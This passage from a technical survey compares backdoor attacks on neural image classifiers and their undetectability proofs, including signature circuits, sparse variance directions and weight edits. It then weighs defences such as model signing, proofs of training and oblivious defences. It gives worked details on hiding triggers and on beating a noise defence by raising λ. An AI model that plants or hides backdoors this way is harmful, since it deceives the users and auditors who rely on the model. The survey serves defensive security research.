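Goldwasser and colleagues compare the attacker's models with those produced by an honest training algorithm. Honest runs produce different weights because training involves random choices, and the attacker's models must be indistinguishable from this range of honest models. An attack that noticeably lowers accuracy is detectable under this definition, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

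Neither weight-editing attack comes with such a distribution. Hong and colleagues compare their models with the originals and with poisoned ones, and Cao and colleagues' theorem refers to a single network, the pruned classifier. If honestly trained networks are the reference, DFBA almost certainly fails the white-box definition, because an efficient tester can look for the equal-sized weights that connect the backdoor path to the logits.

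On greyscale images, DFBA probably fails the black-box definition as well. Each pixel of its trigger is either black or white, so a 4 × 4 patch has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns. A tester who knows the method can paste each pattern onto twenty images, which takes 1.3 million queries, and look for one that makes the network assign all twenty to the same class. In the convolutional MNIST network, the tester does not need to know the trigger's location. This attack is an untested inference from how DFBA computes its trigger. Proposition 1 does not rule it out, because one of the queries activates the backdoor path. With three colour channels, there are 2⁴⁸ patterns, or about 280 trillion, which is too many to try through a query service.

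### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret backdoor key that lets it get any application approved with a very slight change, for instance to the least significant digits of the requested amount.

Their black-box construction relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The attacker adds a circuit that checks signatures alongside the original classifier. As Eggen and colleagues explain, this circuit treats each input as a message with a signature attached. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's answer; otherwise it leaves it unchanged. A signature would fit in an MNIST image if stored in the lowest bit of each pixel's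 brightness, which gives 784 bits and changes no pixel by more than 1/255.

Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree would require forging a signature, which is infeasible without the key. The construction works for any classifier. The clean reference can be the original network itself, because a tester who can only send queries cannot compare files.

This backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has seen many backdoored inputs still cannot make a new one, because each input needs its own signature. A DFBA trigger is the same in every image, so anyone who sees one triggered image can copy the trigger.

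The weights of DFBA's switch neuron reveal the trigger, whereas the signature circuit contains only the public key. A white-box tester would easily find the circuit and know that the model has a backdoor, but could not use it.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to white-box testers. According to Eggen and colleagues, the method converts a network into a Boolean circuit, inserts the backdoor and converts the result back into a network. It hides the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that two with the same behaviour cannot be told apart by their code. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that such obfuscation is far from practical and that even the honest models in this construction must contain obfuscated circuits. An ordinary image classifier contains no such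 circuits, so the guarantee does not apply to a backdoor placed in one.

### A sparse direction in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a white-box construction that needs no obfuscation. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons whose weights are drawn at random and not trained. An honest trainer draws every weight from a normal distribution with variance 1. The network averages the neurons' activations and chooses between two classes depending on whether the average exceeds a threshold.

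The attacker picks a secret direction ν, a unit vector that is zero for all but a few of the d inputs. The attacker then draws each neuron's weights with variance 1 + θ along ν instead of 1, and keeps the variance at 1 in all directions perpendicular to ν. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to an input.

The extra variance changes the answer because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. If a neuron's sum is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, its average output after ReLU is about 0.4s, so a wider spread means a higher average. The next table uses invented values: an input x of length 1 with no component along ν, a trigger of 2ν, and θ = 0.5.

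| Input | Average activation, clean network | Average activation, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| x + 2ν | 0.89 | 1.06 |

With a threshold of 0.97, the trigger changes the answer of the backdoored network only.

A tester who reads the weights has to find the direction with too much variance. Suppose the network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and ν affects 31 inputs equally.

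| What the tester measures | Clean network | Backdoored network | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along ν | 1 | 1.5 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Variance of the weights on one affected input | 1 | 1.016 | 0.045 |
| Largest variance in any direction | about 4 | about 4 | small |

The tester does not know ν, so they cannot make the first measurement, which would expose the backdoor immediately. Looking at single inputs does not help, because the change is smaller than the random error. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, also fails. With as many neurons as inputs, chance alone produces directions with a measured variance of up to 4, so the planted one does not stand out. The tester could instead try every set of 31 inputs, but there are nearly 10⁵⁹ such sets.

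Statisticians call this problem sparse PCA detection. For suitable sizes, they believe that no efficient method solves it, although an exhaustive search would. This belief rests on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose that each pair of people in a large network know each other with probability ½, and that someone may have hidden in it a group who all know one another. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, no one knows an efficient way to tell whether it is there, and the conjecture is that none exists. An efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve this hidden-group problem. The conjecture is well studied but unproven, and it only limits an efficient detector's advantage to o(1), which is a weaker guarantee than a negligible advantage.

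The attacker follows the honest training procedure on the honest data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. The tester is allowed to see the training data as well as the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random Fourier features, which use cosines in place of ReLU, under an assumption about lattice problems from cryptography.

Unlike a trained convolutional network, these networks have only one hidden layer and do not learn their features. In the simplified form above, with many neurons, the average activation depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector, so the network could not distinguish a 3 from an 8 of the same overall brightness. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training algorithms. The result shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but it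 is not evidence that a particular attack such as DFBA is undetectable.

Even an undetectable backdoor may not be worth having. Most classifiers have adversarial examples without one, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the Fourier construction, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner.

### Adding noise to a trained network

A trained network has no known distribution of clean weights in which to hide a sparse direction. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* solves this by creating one. Its attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers after the convolutional part. Take the list w of trained weights that lead into one edited neuron. The two models to distinguish contain

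- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored model: w + η + ξs.

Here η is independent Gaussian noise on every weight, s is a secret sparse direction for the layer, and ξ is a random number for each neuron. The attacker also computes a faint pattern, at most 24/255 per pixel, that makes the convolutional part produce features with a large component along s.

The proof shows how to use any detector to solve sparse PCA. Given samples that are either pure noise or noise with extra variance along a hidden direction, one scales them, adds them to the trained weights and gives the resulting model to the detector. This model has exactly the distribution of the clean reference if the samples are pure noise, and exactly that of the backdoored model otherwise. The detector's output therefore distinguishes the two kinds of samples with the same advantage. Knowing the original weights does not help, because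 subtracting them leaves only the samples. For several layers, the proof replaces one clean layer at a time with a backdoored one and adds up the advantages.

Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the trained network instead of the trained network itself, and that no ordinary training process produces such copies. The paper defends this choice of clean reference without citing Eggen and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the passage is a reply. It argues that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its behaviour. If the noisy copy behaves like the clean original, a sound detector must pass it, and so cannot reliably flag the backdoored model.

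This is a good answer for detectors that must never flag a harmless model, but a cautious user may not need that guarantee. If the noise left a recognisable mark on trained weights, the user could treat the mark as evidence that someone had altered the file, and reject both the noisy copy and the backdoored model. The theorem does not rule out such a test for tampering.

The noisy copy is guaranteed to give the same label as the original only on inputs where the original's top logit leads by a sufficient margin. The paper repeatedly says that the two agree on every input, but its lemma does not prove this. In the experiments, they agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. The optimised trigger affected both about equally, which supports the view that the noise alone does not create a backdoor.

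A bigger problem is the size of the networks. The theorem describes what happens as layers become arbitrarily wide, and the paper gives no explicit rate because the planted clique conjecture has none. The theorem therefore doesn't specify a tester's advantage for a layer with 512 inputs, and the measured accuracies suggest that it can be large. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 86.8% for the noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 78.3% for the backdoored models, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If these values are roughly normally distributed, a tester who flags everything below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the clean ones, an advantage of more than 0.9. This test needs only labelled images, which the tester has under the paper's threat model. The theorem could still hold in the limit, but the limit is evidently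 a poor guide to this network. For the Vision Transformer, which is not a convolutional network, the gap on CIFAR-10 was only 0.2 points, and the same test would be much weaker.

The paper's detection experiments did not include accuracy. They applied three trigger searches to ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies in each of nine settings. These are the totals across all nine settings.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean references flagged |
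|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

The paper reports a mean advantage of 0.12 and calls this close to random guessing. This mean is taken over absolute differences between small groups, so a detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would average about 0.16. In the totals, Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance, while UNICORN may have had a small real advantage. If the models were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as UNICORN's only about 3% of the time.

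Eggen and colleagues object, second, that the proof assumes ReLU, which many newer networks do not use. This objection affects the part of the theory that shows the trigger's signal reaching the output. The proof that the edit is hard to detect concerns only the weights, so it does not depend on the activation function.

### Hiding in directions that training creates

Eggen and colleagues keep the natural reference but do not prove undetectability. They train a classifier with an extra linear layer before the output, then modify that layer to increase the variance of its weights along a chosen direction. They then merge it into the output layer, so the delivered network has the standard architecture. The direction is a sparse version of the one that best separates two classes, such as ships and trucks, in the network's internal features. A computed trigger shifts the features of ship images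 along this direction until the network classifies them as trucks.

Eggen and colleagues give two reasons why the proof for random networks does not carry over to trained ones. Trained weights do not follow a known distribution, and the backdoor's direction is not random. A tester can estimate the direction by separating the classes the same way the attacker does, and ten classes give only 45 pairs to try. The variance the backdoor adds therefore has to be hard to distinguish from the unusual variances that training produces anyway. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test can tell a planted increase in variance from a learned one with useful reliability, but they do not know which edit strengths meet this condition.

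The conjecture also assumes that the tester is a customer who lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train clean models for comparison. Without this restriction, the tester could measure how much the variance along each of the 45 directions normally differs between honest networks. By contrast, the tester in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition knows the honest training algorithm and may run it.

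A drop in accuracy could again reveal the backdoor. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 91% with a backdoor that made it classify ships as trucks, and to 89% with one that made it classify deer as horses. The edit's effect on the trigger's success rate also varies widely. The ship trigger fooled the unedited network 33% of the time and the edited one 93% of the time. In a Vision Transformer, a trigger for classifying cars as trucks worked 91% of the time without the edit and 95% with it.

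### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability, but for a different kind of backdoor. Their networks start with a layer of random Gaussian weights that compresses n inputs into m numbers and stays fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't magnify or shrink the difference between two signals by more than a bounded factor.

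The backdoor is a list z of whole numbers that the first layer maps almost to zero. If A stands for the first layer's weights, then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so adding z to any input x barely changes the output. For a single output with weights 1.3, −0.7 and −0.6, for example, z could be (1, 1, 1), because the three weights add up to zero.

Honestly generated random layers have such lists too, since there are far more possible inputs than clearly different outputs. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody can find one efficiently, but the attacker draws the layer so that they know one from the start. A tester with unlimited computing power could find a suitable z, but this wouldn't show that the network has a backdoor, because a clean network also has such a z.

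If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 784 pixels compressed to 8 numbers, this is 0.1, so even an ideal tester would guess right at most 55% of the time. The key's owner can make two outputs closer than anyone else can, by a factor that grows roughly like 2^(n/m), or 2⁹⁸ in this example, before smaller corrections.

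This backdoor gives its owner pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, but it does not make the network assign an arbitrary picture to a target class. The small MNIST network from the earlier example does not meet the conditions, because its first layer is trained and expands 784 numbers to 9,216, and because ReLU can erase differences between inputs completely.

### The guarantees compared

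In the next table, "trained" means that the network learned its weights in the usual way before the attacker changed them. The two 2026 attacks on trained image classifiers leave the convolutional filters unchanged, so neither comes with a proof, or even a conjecture, about edited filters like those of DFBA.

| Attack | Network | Tester's access | Clean reference | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
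| Handcrafted, Hong and colleagues | Trained, fully connected or convolutional | Whatever each tested defence used | None defined | None | None; the attack passed a list of tests |
| DFBA, Cao and colleagues | Trained, fully connected or convolutional | Outputs and input gradients | The pruned classifier | No tested input activates the path | Same result as for the pruned classifier |
| Signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier, plus a checking circuit | Queries | The original model | Signatures are unforgeable | Black-box, computational |
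| Sparse direction, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All weights and training data | Honest random weights | Sparse PCA is hard | White-box, computational, o(1) |
| Obfuscation, Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks containing obfuscated circuits | All weights | Honest networks with obfuscated circuits | Secure obfuscation exists | White-box, computational |
| Sparse Backdoor, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Trained, with edits to fully connected layers | All weights and the data distribution | Trained weights plus Gaussian noise | Sparse PCA is hard; noise leaves the labels unchanged | White-box, computational, o(1) for ever wider layers |
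| Latent direction, Eggen and colleagues | Trained ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | All weights, but no clean models | Honestly trained weights, distribution unknown | The tester cannot train clean models | Conjecture only |
| Colliding inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues | Fixed random first layer, restricted later layers | All weights, unlimited computing | Honest training of the same network | None for hiding; lattice problems are hard for the key's value | White-box, statistical, up to about √(m/n) |

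## What can a model's user rely on if inspection is not enough?

Hong and colleagues believe that no tool will ever find and remove every backdoor from an arbitrary network. They suggest changing the conditions under which users accept a model, for example by making suppliers prove how they trained it.

### The argument that no defence is complete

Hong and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with ordinary software. Suppose a company orders a program and receives only the compiled version, machine instructions without readable source code. Scanners can recognise known malicious code, and other tools can remove instructions that never run, but nobody expects an automatic tool to find every new backdoor. They think an edited network is similar, because the attacker can set millions of weights to any value. An attacker who makes adversarial examples has much less freedom and may, for example,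 only be able to change 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each. Researchers have found defences that provably work against such attacks.

Hong and colleagues also cite results from complexity theory. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every network. Recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, can carry out any computation, so no program can answer every question about them correctly.

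The result on recurrent networks doesn't apply to the image classifiers that the two weight-editing attacks target. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so the number of images is finite and a program could in principle try them all. NP-hardness does apply, but only to the worst case. A method that is too slow to use on some networks may be fast on the ones an attacker produces. DFBA probably produces networks that are easy to check, since a defender should be able to read its trigger from the signs of the first-layer weights. To hide a backdoor behind a hard problem, an attacker has to create hard cases whose solution only they know. Cryptographic keys make this possible, but neither weight-editing attack uses anything like them.

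Rejecting every network stops all backdoors, so the claim only makes sense for defences that accept most clean networks. Users could also insist on networks that are easy to check. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have verified networks with a million parameters, often because the designers made them easy to analyse. They doubt that interpretable networks would solve the problem, because a connection with a known purpose can also have a hidden one, and because people who could understand a network line by line could write an ordinary program instead.

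Hong and colleagues state all this as a belief and do not prove it. Goldwasser and colleagues provide stronger support by constructing backdoors that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Their proofs rule out a complete inspection method, but only for the networks they cover.

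### Comparing a model with its original

If an attacker has edited and reposted a public model, the user can compare the copy with the original. The easiest way is to compare their cryptographic hashes. The SHA-256 hash function, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Changing even one of the small MNIST network's 3.3 million parameters changes the hash, so the comparison reveals even an edit that no efficient test of the weights could detect. But a different hash may also have a harmless cause, such as conversion to another file format.

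A user who has both the original model and the modified one can subtract their weights. For DFBA on the small MNIST network, this would leave up to about 3,600 differences, concentrated in one filter or neuron per layer. Someone who knows the attack would find that pattern suspicious, but the subtraction shows only where the weights changed, not why. The comparison also has limited practical use, because a user who has the original can run that instead.

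A user may want a copy that someone has fine-tuned for a new task. Fine-tuning changes most of the weights, so the copy's hash will always differ from the original's, whether or not someone also added a backdoor. Subtracting the original weights might still expose DFBA, which can replace a weight of 0.05 with 10, because fine-tuning usually makes much smaller changes. But an attacker could hide small edits among those changes. If a contractor trained the model from scratch, the user has no original to compare it with.

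A hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the user finds it. Developers can solve this problem by signing their models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the developer lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. Users check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with the list.

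The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends this approach. According to its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), it completely eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model. This holds only if users check who signed the model, because an attacker can sign an edited copy with their own key.

Signing also helps against insiders. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could change it between training and publication. It advises users to check the signature just before loading the model into memory. This check would detect an employee's edit to the stored file, unless the employee also controls the signing key or the computer that runs the check.

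Signing does not protect users from a dishonest training contractor, who can sign the backdoored model. Suppliers can also sign claims about how they trained a model or how well it scored. The signature only establishes who made the claim, so users know which supplier to stop trusting if the claim turns out to be false.

### Proving how a supplier trained a model

A user who doesn't trust the supplier needs evidence about the training itself. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a proof of training, in which the supplier demonstrates that a model came from a public training algorithm. The supplier publishes commitments to the data and the weights, which are short fingerprints that prevent later changes without revealing the contents. For each training step, the supplier then proves that the new weights follow from the previous ones and the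 current batch of images. If the supplier trains honestly and then overwrites one neuron per layer, the delivered weights no longer match the last step, and the proof fails. This works against both weight-editing attacks, however well hidden the backdoor is.

Checking the proof has to be much faster than repeating the training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how current systems achieve this in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The supplier first rewrites the training step as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of the work consists of long sums. To check a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the verifier asks n random questions, each of which halves the remaining problem, and will almost certainly catch a supplier who claims a false total. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the supplier proves that every input-output pair is in a fixed table. Proving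 is far slower than training because the supplier has to account for every intermediate value.

Zero-knowledge proofs vary widely in the computing resources they require. *zkDL* (2023) and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) give proofs of training for networks with 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers low-rank fine-tuning of language models, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores.

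| System | What the supplier proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Training steps with 64 examples each | 10 million | Under 1 second per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Training steps with 16 examples each | 10 million | 15 minutes per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | Low-rank fine-tuning steps | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on text that an auditor chooses | 1.1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds, for the operations covered |

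At 15 minutes per step, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about a month, and 100 passes would take nine years. *zkDL* takes much less time, but the networks differ, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues also merge the proofs of all steps into one. The merged proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted.

The fine-tuning proofs take about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Memory is also a limit. Xia and colleagues found that proving one step for a 13-billion-parameter model, with an input of 2,048 tokens, needed more memory than a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes has. On a processor with 80 gigabytes, it took 327 seconds.

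The larger model sizes in the table can mislead, because they come from proofs of fine-tuning, which do not cover the training of the original weights. If those weights already contain a backdoor, a supplier can fine-tune the model honestly and deliver the backdoor with a valid proof. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove the full training of a large language model. The scores they certify do not rule out a backdoor either. The supplier must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, and so cannot tailor the model to it, but a backdoored model can still score well on any test that doesn't contain the trigger.

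A third-party auditor can instead repeat the training, which takes less computation. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and because they round after each addition, two honest runs can end with slightly different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that removes these differences so that the auditor can reproduce the run, and reports that it is 220 times more efficient per step than the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues. However, the user needs an auditor who has enough computing power and whom the supplier trusts with the data.

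Hong and colleagues regarded the same hardware differences as an obstacle to proofs of training. Existing proof systems avoid the problem by verifying a rounded version of the computation in exact arithmetic. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) developed a theoretical alternative in which both the prover and the verifier may round. The verifier accepts an honest result within Δ₀ of the exact one, and very probably rejects any result further away than a larger distance Δ. For a proof of training, Δ would have to be small enough that no change within it could add a backdoor.

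### Who chooses the randomness and the data

A supplier can follow the agreed algorithm exactly and still plant a backdoor through the choice of random numbers, as in the white-box attacks of Goldwasser and colleagues. A proof that the supplier followed the algorithm does not rule out such a backdoor if it takes the random numbers as given.

Testing the numbers afterwards is not enough. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell the attacker's random layer from an honest one. The user therefore has to control how the supplier draws them, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

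- The user supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that they sampled the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together. Each server commits to its own random number before seeing the others, and the servers then combine them. One honest server is enough to make the result random.

For the small MNIST network, the random choices include the starting values of its 3.3 million parameters and usually the order of the training images. The parties could agree on a short random seed and use a standard generator to derive all of these choices from it.

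The data need the same care, because a supplier can also give a valid proof of training on poisoned images. This is not a problem if the user provides the images. If the supplier collects them privately, the user knows only that the supplier didn't change them after committing to them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors later ask for proven answers to questions about the committed data. The auditors would still have to know which questions would reveal the poisoning.

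Proof of training therefore protects the user against a contractor who provides only computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the supplier also provides the expertise, because the user then has no training procedure of their own to check the supplier's work against. A proof attached to a public model would also reveal edits by an insider or someone re-hosting the model, but a trusted developer's signature does this with almost no work.

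### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences process a model's answers so that a backdoor has no effect, without first checking whether the model has one. The user only needs to be able to query the model, so in principle such a defence works whether the attacker is a contractor, a re-hoster or an insider, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the defence itself.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2022. The user adds random noise to an input, runs the classifier on the noisy copies, and combines the answers. The noise has to be somewhat larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so the user must know how large that change can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

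A calculation for DFBA's switch neuron illustrates the method and this weakness. Suppose the neuron has sixteen weights of size 0.1 and the default λ of 0.1, and the user adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel.

| Treatment of noisy pixels | λ | Noisy copies of a triggered image that activate the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 0.1 | 84% |
| Limited to the range 0–1 | 0.1 | 15% |
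| Limited to the range 0–1 | 0.3 | 99% |

Unrestricted noise raises the neuron's sum as often as it lowers it, so the trigger still works under a majority vote. Limiting the pixels to their valid range disables the backdoor, because the trigger's pixels are already at the extremes and noise in them can then only lower the sum. An attacker who expects this defence can restore the backdoor by raising λ to 0.3.

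Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out a more general flaw in adding noise. It helps only if the model is right about most inputs near the one in question, and an attacker can make the model wrong about all of them. Their method therefore queries the model at inputs that look random, where an accurate model is very probably right, and works out the answer from its outputs.

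Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 50 safely, the user draws a random number, such as 17, and uses the program to compute 30 + 17 and 50 − 17, and then to add the results, 47 and 33. All three answers are correct more than half the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

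The method comes with proofs for three kinds of task:

- **Linear functions.** The user picks two random points on a line with the input in question, draws a straight line through the model's two answers, and reads off the value at the input. The user repeats this and takes the median. In the basic version, the guaranteed error is 20n times the model's typical error for n input values. With 784 inputs, a final error of at most 0.1 requires a model that is accurate to about 0.000006 almost everywhere.
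- **Polynomials.** A similar method works, but the error grows much faster with the polynomial's degree.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of inputs that are each 1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. In a Fourier-heavy function, none of the nonzero weights is very small. Examples are functions that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees. An accurate model has to contain all the important products, whatever the attacker did. The user finds them by querying the model and estimates their weights again from clean data, so the new model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

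These guarantees hold for any model with good accuracy, which the user can measure. However, the correct labels must be close to a function of one of these kinds, and the main results also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over the possible values, which photographs and handwritten digits are not. Image recognition also lacks the structure that makes the method work. The sums 47 and 33 add up to the answer to 30 + 50, but knowing that two random pictures show a 3 and a 7 doesn't help identify the digit in a third. The proofs therefore don't extend to the convolutional classifiers that Hong, Cao and their colleagues attacked.
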